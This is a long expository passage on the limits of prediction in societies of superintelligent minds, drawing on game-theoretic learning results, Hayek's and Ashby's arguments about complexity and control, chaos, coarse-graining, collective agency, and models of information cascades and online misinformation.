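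Suppose Bea has been alternating, so Ann expects tails next and decides to show tails. If Bea predicts well, she foresees this and shows heads, and Ann's forecast is wrong. Every pair of definite choices makes at least one forecast wrong, so both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises. But a strictly rational player randomises only when both options have exactly the same expected value. If Bea thinks Ann will show heads with probability 0.127, she will randomise only if her liking for the coke, the chips and the money she might have to spend makes her two options exactly equal in value at that probability. Only finitely many histories are possible by this point, so she has only finitely many possible forecasts, while her tastes can vary continuously. The probability that the two options are exactly equal is therefore zero.

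This version of the argument, which the economist James Jordan had used before, assumes that players ignore the future. Foster and Young extend it to players who look ahead. They start from a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives each action a positive probability. They alter each payoff once, by a small random amount drawn from a continuous range. The players know the range but not each other's payoffs, and they learn only from observed actions. If the range is small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, and that play never comes close to equilibrium in the long run. According to the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, the failure occurs "a positive fraction of the time", so players may still predict well in many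 rounds.

Foster and Young point out that even when the players' own forecasts fail, an outside observer may still find regular averages. In fictitious play, a simple learning rule, each player assumes that the opponent's past frequencies will continue and chooses the best response to them. In games like matching pennies, the long-run frequencies then approach the equilibrium ones, although the players' individual moves do not become random. However, Nachbar reports that with more than two players or more than two actions, the frequencies may never settle, and play can cycle in ways that are obvious to an outside analyst and unnoticed by the players.

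The theorem assumes unusually strict rationality. A player who accepts a payoff slightly below the best could randomise without being exactly indifferent between her options, and the proof would not apply to her. It also does not apply if players can learn about each other's preferences other than by watching their actions.

### Reflective oracles

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) identifies a large set of strategies that contains best responses to beliefs about the whole set. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may consult the oracle too, even about its own output.

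The oracle avoids contradiction even when a program asks it which of two outputs the program is more likely to give, and then gives the other one. This is because the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. If it tosses a fair coin, the program gives each output half the time, so a random answer is allowed. The program is in effect playing matching pennies against a prediction of itself, and the solution is the same.

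Programs with access to the oracle can follow every computable strategy, as well as best responses to beliefs about all such programs, so the grain of truth condition holds again. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the set of these programs need not contain deterministic versions of its own best responses. Nachbar's neutrality condition requires some of those deterministic versions, so this is presumably how the construction avoids his theorem. The construction is also consistent with Foster and Young's result, which allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. Computable payoffs, which Wyeth and colleagues assume, are such an exception.

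No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues show that one is limit computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's answers. Their program builds larger and larger tables of answers, checks each table by running the relevant programs for a limited number of steps, and backtracks when it reaches a dead end. Every answer eventually settles, but there is no general way to know when, even for a superintelligent mind that could get through more of the tables.

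A less obvious limitation is that all the players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point for the players' beliefs about one another. Some of the coordination that learning was supposed to explain is therefore built in from the start. It is unclear what would play the oracle's role in a real society of superintelligent minds, though a shared design or convention might partly do so.

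The 2016 paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem followed immediately. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, say it did not fully prove this, and they prove it for repeated games that the players know. If the players do not know what game they are in, good reasoning is not enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails and the other always shows heads. The first player wins when the two match, which happens in two thirds of the rounds. Both could easily do better, but each began with a strong belief that any departure from its routine would bring zero reward forever, so neither tries anything else.

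A method called Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The player picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a time as if it were true, which leads the player to explore. If all players do this, the probability that each is playing within any chosen margin of a best response approaches 1 over time. The result does not establish how long this takes or which behavior the players will settle into. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that two such players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma need not learn to cooperate, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their initial beliefs and on chance.

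### A crowded bar and chaotic learning

The economist W. Brian Arthur described a similar problem for a crowd in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). Each week, 100 people decide independently whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, which is pleasant only if fewer than 60 come. They know only the past attendance. If they all use the same forecasting rule and it predicts 44, all 100 go. If it predicts 75, nobody goes. Any shared rule of this kind makes its own forecast wrong, no matter how sophisticated it is, just like the public forecasts that have no fixed point.

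Arthur simulated people who each had their own handful of simple rules for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and who acted on whichever had been most accurate lately. Attendance went up and down irregularly, but its average stayed close to 60. When too many of the rules in use predicted a quiet night, too many people came, those predictions turned out wrong, and some people switched to other rules. This kept correcting the mix of rules in use. Someone who knew the set-up could have forecast the long-run average but not how many people would come the next Thursday.

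Disagreement kept attendance near 60, and greater intelligence might reduce that disagreement. Superintelligent minds with the same data and the same best method would make the same forecast, and the bar would be either packed or empty. They could avoid this by randomising. If each went with probability 0.6, attendance would average 60 with a standard deviation of about 5. But each would have to recognise that they all reason alike and stop trying to outguess the rest. The same applies to AI agents that compete for a scarce resource.

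Learning may not settle even on an average pattern. In *Complex Dynamics in Learning Complicated Games* (2013), Galla and Farmer randomly generated two-player games with many possible moves for each player. Their simulated players gradually shifted towards moves that would have done well in the past. When the players forgot the past quickly, play converged to a single stable pattern. With longer memories, players whose interests aligned could settle into any of a huge number of stable patterns, depending on where they began. When their interests conflicted, play often became chaotic, in so many dimensions that it was effectively random.

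Chaos severely limits the benefit of better measurement. If a small error in measuring the players doubles every round, measuring them a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 rounds. Type forecasts do better here as well. In the chaotic games, the players' total payoffs alternated between quiet periods and bursts of rapid change, and extreme swings were more common than in a bell curve, much as in financial markets. An observer could learn roughly how often bursts occur, but not when the next one will come.

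These players followed a simple rule and did not try to model each other, so the result is only weak evidence about superintelligent minds. A more capable player would look for patterns in its opponent's learning and exploit them. The simulations do not show whether play would still be chaotic if both players did this. They do suggest that a longer memory can make play less stable, although one might expect the opposite.

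### If every player becomes more capable

Foster and Young's result is probably the least likely to hold as minds become more capable, because it assumes that players can observe only each other's actions. Minds that could read each other's code would not have to infer preferences from how the other plays matching pennies. But reading Bea's code would not tell Ann which side of the penny Bea will show if the code uses a physical source of randomness. When interests conflict, a player has more reason to randomise against a better predictor, so if both players get better at predicting, each may remain about as unpredictable to the other as before.

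Greater capability may also make minds slower to learn to predict one another. A common way to choose initial beliefs is to give each strategy a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. By the same arithmetic as before, a player can then give a deterministic opponent's actual move a probability of one half or less at most about K times. K might be a few hundred for a simple opponent, but many trillions for a superintelligent mind. The actual number may be lower, and minds with a common origin would start with far better guesses about one another. But such similar minds are also the most likely to all choose the bar at the same time.

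Members of the collective are easier to predict when they want to be. J. Storrs Hall writes in his Foresight Institute essay that a mind could make its own future predictable by forcing itself to follow a list of actions prepared today, though he thinks that would not be very intelligent. In matching pennies, an opponent who knew the list could win every round. But following such a list is sensible when the aim is to meet at the same place or drive on the same side of the road, and superintelligent minds could presumably make such commitments more credible than people can.

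Most of these theorems concern one player's next action, whereas a crash or a pile-on is the sum of many actions. If a million members each toss a fair coin to decide whether to sell, nobody can predict any one member's choice, but the share who sell will almost certainly be within 0.2 percentage points of one half. A large society of unpredictable minds can therefore be very predictable as a whole if its members act independently. In a cascade they influence one another, so a few chance actions early on can determine what the rest do.

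## Theory: does it take a larger mind to understand the whole?

A mind far larger than any member of a society could perhaps follow a cascade from its first chance actions to its end. The larger-mind claim is that only such a mind could understand the society at all. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the most careful argument of this kind, but about brains rather than societies.

### Hayek's argument about brains

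In *The Sensory Order* (1952), Hayek describes the brain as an apparatus that sorts incoming signals into classes. He argues that we explain an event by building a model of it from parts that the brain has already classified by what they do in different circumstances. Explanation is therefore a kind of classification and is subject to any limits on classification.

Hayek measures the complexity of an object by the number of classes to which it belongs. An apparatus that can tell any two objects apart must respond differently to every combination of classes, and there are far more combinations than classes. If objects differ in ten yes-or-no properties, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of object. His simplest illustration is a machine that sorts objects by length. Each object has only one length, but the machine needs a different response for each of many lengths.

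He concludes that a classifier must be more complex than anything it classifies. A model-builder must be more complex still, because it has to represent how each part would behave in situations other than the actual one. So no brain can fully explain itself or another brain as complex as itself. A more complex brain might explain ours but not itself, and the same limit would apply to every brain more complex than that.

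In *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, Lewis traces the argument to a 1943 essay. Hayek did not compare it with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what formal systems can prove, until 1962. The argument therefore has to be judged without relying on the theorem, and one step looks weak. Hayek measures an object's complexity by counting its properties, but he measures the complexity of the apparatus that classifies it by counting all the kinds of object the apparatus can tell apart. A camera sensor with a million black-or-white pixels can register 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different pictures, yet each picture has the same number of pixels as the sensor. If both are measured the same way, an apparatus can classify objects about as complex as itself.

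A more modest conclusion is that a brain using its whole capacity to model an equal would have none left for anything else. A complete model of itself would also have to include that model, which would have to include itself, and so on. Self-description is still possible, since programmers can write a program that prints its own complete code, but having the code is not the same as knowing what the program will do.

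### Explaining the principle

Hayek thought people could explain the principle on which their own brains work, and his book attempts to do so. For example, someone can know how clocks work without being able to predict how fast a particular clock will run or where its hands will be at a given moment. Hayek calls such knowledge an "explanation of the principle" and contrasts it with an explanation of the detail, though he regards the difference as one of degree.

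In *The Sensory Order*, Hayek also accepts that people who understood the brain's principle might build a machine that reproduces its action and predicts what it will do. They would be like someone who builds a calculating machine and knows that its answers will follow the rules of arithmetic, but not what the answers will be. By the same reasoning, superintelligent minds might build a simulator that forecasts their society well, even if none of them could follow its calculations. *Hayek's Terra Incognita of the Mind*, however, attributes to him the view that neither man nor machine can ever predict the human mind.

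Hayek later applied the same distinction to economics and other sciences of what he called complex phenomena. He thought these sciences could explain only "the appearance of certain patterns or orders", not individual events (quoted in Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science*). Pattern predictions can still be tested. For example, the prediction that runs on small banks become more common after a nearby bank fails could turn out to be false, even though it doesn't specify a bank or a date. Most type forecasts are pattern predictions.

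In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek argued that the quantitative data about complex phenomena are necessarily limited. Scheall, in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, distinguishes this data problem from a theory problem, which is that a model may be too loosely specified to imply one particular outcome even with all the data. Superintelligence would presumably help more with theory than with data, because many of the missing data would be inside other members' minds. Weimer (2020) holds that we can never predict any particular event in a highly complex system. This is stricter than Hayek's view in *The Sensory Order*, where he describes the difficulty of predicting weather and living things as a practical limit that people can hope to keep pushing back.

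### Ashby's law and the good regulator

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby reached a similar-sounding limit in the 1950s by studying control. His law of requisite variety concerns a regulator that responds to disturbances to keep some outcome steady. Suppose there are 1,000 possible disturbances, and each would lead to a different outcome if the regulator always gave the same response. A regulator with only ten responses must use at least one of them for 100 or more disturbances, so at least 100 different outcomes remain possible. To guarantee a single outcome, it would need 1,000 responses.

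Hillis (2019), in *Emergences*, states the law more strongly, claiming that a controller needs as many states as the thing it controls and that individuals therefore cannot control corporations or nation states. But how much variety a regulator needs depends on what it has to keep steady. A thermostat with two states can keep a room at a steady temperature, although the air in the room has an astronomical number of states, because nearly all the differences between those states have no effect on the temperature. Similarly, a regulator might need an enormous range of responses to stop every false rumour, but only a few to stop rumours from emptying a bank.

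In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They defined the best regulators as those that make the outcome as predictable as possible, and proved that the simplest of these always gives the same response to the same state of the system. "Model" here means only a rule that assigns a response to each state, and the rule may assign the same response to millions of states. A thermostat satisfies the theorem, so the theorem doesn't prove that a controller must contain a detailed simulation of whatever it controls, though people often cite it as proof of this.

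Both results are about control, which can be harder than understanding. Hillis, for example, thinks Facebook's business model led it to help conspiracy-theory groups without anyone at the company deciding that it should. If he is right, one person can understand in outline an emergent effect of a system that he thinks no individual can control.

### Room for a thousand minds

The claim that it takes a larger mind to understand the whole is mostly arithmetic if it is about storage. If each of a thousand minds holds 10¹⁵ bits, together they hold 10¹⁸, and no member has room for more than a thousandth of that.

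A member may not have to store the full total. If the minds are near-copies that share all but one part in 10,000 of their contents, each differs from the common design in only 10¹¹ bits. A member already holds the common design, so it could record the differences of all thousand minds in 10¹⁴ bits, a tenth of its memory. The storage problem is worst in a varied society, though variety also has advantages, such as keeping members from all choosing the same bar.

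Even in a varied society, a member could know a great deal about the others. If it set aside 1% of its memory for them, it would have 10¹⁰ bits for each, or more than a gigabyte. In a society of a billion such minds, the same 1% would allow 10,000 bits each, about a page of text. A page might be plenty for predicting how someone usually reacts to rumours, but probably not for predicting what they will do when a particular rumour arrives.

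### Keeping pace and running ahead

A larger mind that could store everyone's state would still have to work out what happens next. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can predict its outcome with much less computation than the process itself uses. This idea is close to Bedau's weak emergence, but it bears more directly on how large a mind would need to be to help.

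Suppose a larger mind consists of many parts, each as fast as one member of the society. It could keep pace with events by assigning one part to simulate each member. But members react to one another's messages, so the simulation must work through the exchanges in order, and doubling the number of parts would not necessarily make it run faster than the society. To give any warning, the mind would need faster parts or a way to predict the outcome without simulating every exchange.

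There is some mathematical support for this. Wolfram studied rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. One such system, rule 110, can carry out any computation if it starts from the right row. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting it is P-complete. This means that if there are problems that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently but that many processors working in parallel cannot solve dramatically faster, predicting rule 110 is one of them. Most computer scientists believe such problems exist.

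Nobody has shown that a society of superintelligent minds would be irreducible in this way. The proof for rule 110 concerns the hardest starting rows, and a typical rumour may be much easier to predict. Irreducibility also limits only exact prediction, which few people need for a society.

Results about cascades on networks have a similar weakness. In a standard model, each member who acts has one chance to set off each neighbour and succeeds with a known probability. Wei Chen and colleagues proved in 2010 that calculating the exact average size of the resulting cascade is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle, a problem for which nobody knows an efficient method. But a forecaster doesn't need the exact average, because it can simulate the cascade 10,000 times and measure how often more than a tenth of the society joins. The result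 will be within about one percentage point of the true probability 95% of the time for a network of any size, though each simulation takes longer on a larger network.

The forecaster must still know the network and the probabilities, and a larger mind might well estimate them better. Once the forecaster has good estimates, being larger helps very little. If the true probability of a large cascade is 30%, a perfect forecaster in this model can only say 30%, because which cascades grow depends on chance events that have not happened yet.

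### Chaos and forecast horizons

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, ask what a superintelligence constrained only by the laws of physics could not predict, however much computing power and memory it had. The limits they describe therefore apply to a larger mind as much as to a member of the collective.

Their main example is chaos. Weather simulations are fairly reliable for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place. As in the chaotic games, better measurement extends the forecast only a little. If errors double every day, a mind that measures the starting state a thousand times more precisely gains about ten days of warning. To gain a year, it would have to measure about 10¹¹⁰ times more precisely, which quantum uncertainty makes impossible however intelligent the mind is.

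It is unclear how far this applies to superintelligent minds. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but they leave open whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. Digital minds might be easier to predict in one respect, because computers correct small physical errors. An outsider could therefore start from an exact copy of every member, with no measurement error. But it would not have an exact copy of the outside world, where the members get their news, or know the order in which their messages will arrive. If one message arriving a moment early can change who hears a rumour first, the outsider's copy of the society will soon diverge from the original.

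Type forecasts usually survive chaos, but Heninger and Johnson describe two exceptions. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics change unpredictably. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into different kinds of behaviour depending on how it starts. A society that could become either calm or prone to panics, depending on a few early events, would be multistable. Its members could not forecast how often panics would occur until they knew which kind of society theirs had become. This seems to be one of the more serious threats to type forecasts, and a larger mind would face it too.

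### Coarse-graining

The strongest version of the larger-mind claim is that members cannot understand even the mechanism behind their society's behaviour. The usual reply is that they can use coarse-graining, which means describing a system by its aggregate properties instead of tracking each part. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without knowing where any molecule is, and researchers have begun to apply the same statistical methods to populations of AI agents.

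Coarse-graining can work even when a system's detailed behavior is complex. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld (2004) tested it on all 256 of Wolfram's simplest systems. They replaced each block of a few cells with a single cell and looked for a rule that the shortened row would obey exactly. They found such a rule for 240 of the systems, including rule 110, so a system can be irreducible in detail and still have features that are easy to predict.

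Rule 146 shows how this can happen. Its patterns look random, but three black cells in a row can appear only where there were five in a row one step earlier, so every long black stretch loses one cell from each end at every step. Anyone can predict when the last such stretch will disappear without following the rest of the pattern.

The example also shows a weakness in the reply. Few people would have wanted to know about long black stretches, and the coarse rule for them doesn't help predict the rest of the pattern. A society might likewise have many predictable features but none that would help predict a crash.

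One useful summary of cascades is R, the average number of others that each acting member causes to act. If R is less than 1, a cascade that starts with one member reaches 1/(1 − R) members on average, which is 10 if R is 0.9 and 100 if R is 0.99. A member who knows this formula understands why a society that becomes slightly more reactive can suddenly have far larger cascades, and needs to store only one number to do so. But the size of the next cascade is still very uncertain. In the simplest version of the model, with R = 0.9, about 41% of cascades end with the first member, while a few reach hundreds. The standard deviation is 30, three times the average.

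Hayek's later work on society supports this reply better than his argument about brains does. According to Lewis, Hayek came to hold in the 1960s that a market's power to coordinate people's plans depends on how the rules of conduct relate people to one another, and cannot be reduced to the properties of the individuals. Different systems of rules can produce the same overall order. In a 1964 essay he added that an organised structure has abstract features that "recur independently of the particular values of the individual data". If so, an observer can know those features without knowing the data, and a whole being more than its parts does not imply that only a larger mind could understand it.

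Coarse-graining fails in some systems. Heninger and Johnson point out that if a single neuron behaves chaotically, especially in a non-stationary or multistable way, there may be no simple model of it good enough to use in a model of the brain. The same could be true of a superintelligent mind. An average reaction can stand in for a member who only passes rumours on, but not for one whose private reasoning produces an idea that changes how everybody else reacts.

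Someone also has to find the right summary. Israeli and Goldenfeld could try every way of grouping a few cells, but a society has far too many possible summaries to try each one. Intelligence probably matters more than size for this task, as it did for the physicists who discovered that temperature and pressure were worth measuring.

### A larger mind that joins the society

An outsider that held 10¹⁹ bits, ten times as much as the thousand minds together, would have room for the state of every member. If it joined them, the society would hold 1.1 × 10¹⁹ bits, more than the newcomer could hold. Making all thousand members ten thousand times larger also wouldn't help, because each would still hold a thousandth of the total, and their reactions to one another might also become more complicated.

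This is Hayek's regress applied to societies instead of brains. A mind can escape it only by staying outside the society and having no effect on it, which means it cannot warn anyone. The same limit applies to a simulator that the members might build for themselves. Once they act on its forecasts, it becomes part of the society it simulates, so an exact simulation would have to include the simulator.

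The regress applies only to complete models. A forecaster who wants to know what share of the society will join a pile-on does not need a copy of itself. To look for a fixed point, it needs to know only g(F), the others' reaction to its forecast F. There may be no fixed point or several, whatever the forecaster's size. A mind inside a society can therefore have a good coarse model of that society, including its own influence, even though it cannot have a complete one.

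### Could the collective be the larger mind?

If no single member can hold a complete model of the whole, perhaps all of them together can. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues that people are becoming parts of one or more "global brains", planetary networks of AI services, sensors and human users that process information and adapt as a whole. She reasons that if an AI system surpasses humans in at least some respects, spreads across the internet and integrates enough services, then people who send it information and respond to what it sends back become part of it. She thinks AI systems already surpass us in some respects and social-media users are already in such feedback loops. She says it is harder to tell whether any network is integrated enough to count as a global brain, but she expects one within five to ten years if current trends continue.

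A network of this kind could process far more information than any member and still have no model of itself. Schneider compares a person in a global brain to an ant that has no conception of its colony. She uses "system externalism" for the possibility that people do not know the nature of the larger system they belong to. Her reasons concern ownership and secrecy more than size. One app may pass data to several networks, and companies or governments may conceal their parts of those networks. Superintelligent members could remove much of that ignorance by agreeing to disclose their connections. She also observes that no single human fully understands macroeconomics, although groups have developed a good deal of theory about it.

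Schneider also draws on "dissolvence", the loss of freedom that parts undergo when they form a larger system. Cells in an animal, for example, can do less on their own than single-celled organisms can. She thinks this makes complex systems harder to understand. But if joining a society narrows what its members are likely to do, it could also make a coarse description of them more accurate.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a more exact test of whether a group is an agent. A group counts as a collective agent if treating it as one rational agent with a goal predicts its behaviour, including after someone intervenes in it. One example is a common type of learning system made up of an actor and a critic. The critic aims to predict rewards accurately, and the actor chooses whatever the critic rates highest. Neither part aims at the reward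 itself, but the pair behaves like a single agent that does.

They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared the result with a baseline that assumed no change.

| How each country decided | Error when countries are treated as agents | Error if nothing changes |
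|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (a voting system with payments that reward honesty) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

With either of the first two systems, five agents approximated 1,000 citizens very well. When a random citizen decided, the same method did worse than assuming no change. How well an observer can understand a society as a single agent may therefore depend on how the society makes decisions as well as on the observer's capacity. The simulation is a simple illustration. It assumes that every vote ends in an equilibrium, but a society may be furthest from equilibrium during a panic. The coarse model also had to learn how changes in all 1,000 citizens' preferences translate into changes at the level of countries, so using it still took detailed data.

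A cascade can also occur in a group that has no collective agency. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a group is not a goal-directed agent in any interesting sense if its members never change their strategies when circumstances change. But if each depositor at a bank follows a fixed rule such as "withdraw my money when ten others have", one withdrawal can still lead to another until the bank is empty, even though the depositors as a group are not pursuing any goal.

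A group can also be a collective agent without anyone understanding the collective. The actor and the critic contain no model of the agent they form. A society of superintelligent minds could do better by deliberately dividing up the work. Each of the thousand minds could simulate its own part of the society, share its results with the others, and help combine them into a single probability of a crash.

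Every member could read that probability, but none could check all the calculations behind it. A member could compare past forecasts with events, or examine a random sample of the calculations. Prices already give people this kind of limited access. In Lewis's summary of Hayek, prices help people fit their plans together even though the relevant knowledge is spread across the economy and no single mind has all of it. A trader can read the price of wheat without knowing the state of every farm. But if the price suddenly falls, the trader cannot tell from the price alone whether other sellers have learned something about the harvest or are selling only because the price is falling.

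## Theory: how rational minds produce false cascades and pile-ons

A trader who cannot tell why the price of wheat is falling may do best to sell too, since the other sellers might know something. Each trader who reasons this way pushes the price down further. In 1992 two papers showed that a society can settle on a false conclusion in this way even if all its members reason perfectly and want only to be right.

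Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, describes 100 people who choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers her tip, which cancels his own, so he falls back on the 51% and goes to A too. He would have gone there whatever his tip, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and faces the same decision he did. All 100 end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

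### How a cascade forms

The other paper, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), gives a model for calculating how often this happens. Suppose a rumour is equally likely to be true or false, and members decide in turn whether to accept it. Each has one private piece of evidence, called a signal, which is right with probability p. The signals are independent. Members see what earlier members decided but not the signals behind those decisions. Suppose also, as Banerjee does, that an undecided member follows its own signal.

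The first member does what its signal suggests, so the second can infer that signal. The second member makes the same decision if its own signal agrees. If not, the two signals cancel, and it follows its own signal. The first two decisions therefore reveal the first two signals.

If the first two decisions match, the third member knows of two signals on one side and has at most one on the other, so it joins them whatever its own signal. Its decision reveals nothing about its signal, which leaves the fourth member in the same position. From then on, everyone makes the same choice regardless of their own evidence. Economists call this an information cascade. If the first two decisions differ, they cancel out and the third member decides as if it were first.

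If each signal is right 70% of the time, the first two are both right with probability 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.09, and split with probability 0.42. A split only delays the cascade, so the cascade that eventually forms is wrong with probability 0.09/0.58, or about 16%. About 99% of the time, it forms within the first ten decisions.

In the 1992 model, undecided members toss a coin instead. The second member may then join the first despite having the opposite signal. Two matching decisions are therefore weaker evidence, but they still start a cascade, so false cascades are much more common.

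| Each signal is right | Wrong cascades if undecided members follow their own signal | Wrong cascades if they toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 16% | 25% |
| 90% of the time | 1.2% | 6% |
| 99% of the time | 0.01% | 0.5% |

More accurate minds produce fewer false cascades per question, but they may also settle far more questions. If a society of minds that were 99% accurate settled a million separate questions each day, about 100 of them would still end in false cascades. Superintelligent minds also wouldn't be 99% accurate about everything. If they correctly predicted one another's plans only 55% of the time, about 40% of their cascades about those plans would be wrong.

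Small differences in ability can make false cascades more likely. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), calls a member whom others consider better informed a "fashion leader". Suppose the first member is right 71% of the time and all the others 70%. The second member then defers to the first even if its own signal disagrees, and so does everyone after it. The whole society relies on one signal and is wrong 29% of the time instead of 16%. According to the survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, which kept the senior judges from swaying the rest.

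### What members can know from inside

Members of a cascade can do this arithmetic themselves. If each member's own evidence is 70% accurate, they know that about 16% of cascades are wrong, so they can make an excellent type forecast over many questions. But a wrong cascade looks just like a right one. In both, two early decisions matched and everyone since has agreed with them, so the millionth member has no more evidence than the third did about whether the cascade is right.

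It is also rational to join. A member whose own signal disagrees with the cascade should still think the cascade has a 70% chance of being right, because two signals support it and one opposes it. About 70% of later members have signals against a wrong cascade, compared with about 30% for a right one, so anyone who could count those signals could tell whether the cascade was right. But no member has a reason to act on its own signal just to inform the others. Banerjee calls the resulting loss to later members the "herd externality".

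He points out that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might agree to keep the first few from seeing one another's choices. With 70% accuracy, if the first 21 members decided separately, the majority of their decisions would be wrong only about 2.6% of the time, but each of the 21 would be wrong 30% of the time. Overconfidence can have a similar benefit. According to the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, members who overrate their own evidence are more likely to act on it, and so reveal it. Perfectly calibrated superintelligent minds would lose that benefit unless they replaced it with a rule.

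A cascade is also easy to break, however many members have joined it, because it still rests on a lead of two signals. If someone publishes one opposing signal, the lead falls to one, and the next member whose own signal disagrees with the cascade will follow that signal. A cascade can also break merely because the truth might have changed. In an example from the survey, there is a 10% chance that the truth is drawn again at random after the hundredth decision. The truth therefore changes 5% of the time, but the society's behaviour changes more than 9% of the time. A change in behaviour without a change in the truth would look like a fad to an observer who knew the facts.

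### Sharing the evidence

The most direct way to avoid a false cascade is for members to share their signals as well as their decisions. The evidence then keeps accumulating, and a large society almost certainly reaches the right answer. Superintelligent minds could presumably exchange and check evidence much faster than people can.

But sharing evidence helps only if members are willing to reveal it truthfully. A trader who holds a lot of wheat, for example, has a reason to exaggerate good news about its price. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggested in 1992 that actions may be the most credible source of information. The evidence must also be independent. If a thousand near-copies of one mind read the same report and make the same mistake, sharing their conclusions or even their reasoning adds little. And the evidence must be genuine, which it was not in the groups of AI agents that Yu and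 colleagues studied.

Sharing degrees of confidence is a partial substitute. If each member states an exact probability, others can usually work out its signal. But adding only a few possible answers may not help, and can even make things worse. In the survey's example, the truth is either 0 or 1, signals are right 70% of the time, and a member's loss is the square of the distance between its answer and the truth. A member who can answer only 0 or 1 follows its signal and loses 0.3 on average. If it can also answer ½, doing so guarantees a loss of 0.25, so the first member answers ½ whatever its signal. Later members learn nothing from that answer and do the same. With five evenly spaced answers, the group does much better, but if signals are right only 51% of the time, even 49 answers are no better than three.

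### Evidence without a ceiling

Suppose nobody's private evidence can favour one side by more than 3 to 1. Once the earlier decisions favour a side by more than that, no member can have evidence strong enough to disagree. Economists call private evidence with a limit like this a bounded signal. Signals are unbounded if, for any level of confidence short of certainty, a member has some chance of getting evidence that justifies that much confidence in either side.

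Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000 that members who see only one another's decisions eventually learn the truth if and only if their signals are unbounded, as Bikhchandani and colleagues explain. With unbounded signals, there is always some chance that the next member will have strong enough evidence to decide differently from everyone before it. Its decision therefore always carries some information, which accumulates until the society is right.

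A group that eventually decides correctly can take a very long time to do so. Suppose each member gets a number s between 0 and 1, where high numbers are more common if a rumour is true (with density 2s) and low numbers are more common if it is false (with density 2 − 2s). These signals are unbounded, and the first member is right 75% of the time. If it is wrong, the second member becomes more likely to be wrong, and so on. The probability that the first 100 members are all wrong is about 0.3%, and for the first 1,000 it is about 0.03%. A run of errors ten times as long is only about ten times as rare, so the average number of decisions before the first correct one is infinite. This agrees with a general test that the survey attributes to Dinah Rosenberg and Nicolas Vieille.

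Gathering evidence also usually takes time, effort or money. According to the survey, if acquiring private signals takes even a little of these, members eventually stop acquiring them, and learning stops whether or not the signals are bounded. A superintelligent mind would face the same choice if checking a rumour took computing time that it could use for something else.

Superintelligent minds would probably benefit most from unbounded signals in mathematics, where a member that finds a proof can overturn any number of earlier opinions. Evidence about whether a bank will fail next week is much less likely to be that strong.

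### Passing on what one doubts

People in these models want only to be right. *A Model of Online Misinformation* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2023) describes social-media users who also care how others react. The users are fully Bayesian, meaning they update their beliefs perfectly. Each user who receives an article can share it, ignore it or "dislike" it, which means calling it out as misinformation. Users gain from sharing true articles and lose from sharing false ones. They also gain each time someone re-shares what they shared and lose each time someone dislikes it. Disliking an article takes some effort, but the benefit outweighs the effort if the article is false.

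Suppose an article favours the right-wing candidate in an election, and articles from its source are true 30% of the time. True articles favour the better candidate 80% of the time and false ones 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a reader who was 90% sure that the right-wing candidate is better should think the article has a 48% chance of being true. A reader who was 10% sure should put that chance at 14%. Both are reasoning correctly and disagree because they started with different beliefs.

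If sharing a true article has a payoff of 1 and sharing a false one has a payoff of −1, the first reader expects a payoff of about −0.03 from sharing the article, before counting any reactions. If she expects re-shares to add 0.1 and expects nobody to call her out, she will share it even though she thinks it is probably false. If calling out a false article has a payoff of 1 and the effort has a payoff of −0.8, the second reader gains about 0.06 on average by calling it out. How far the article spreads therefore depends heavily on who is connected to whom.

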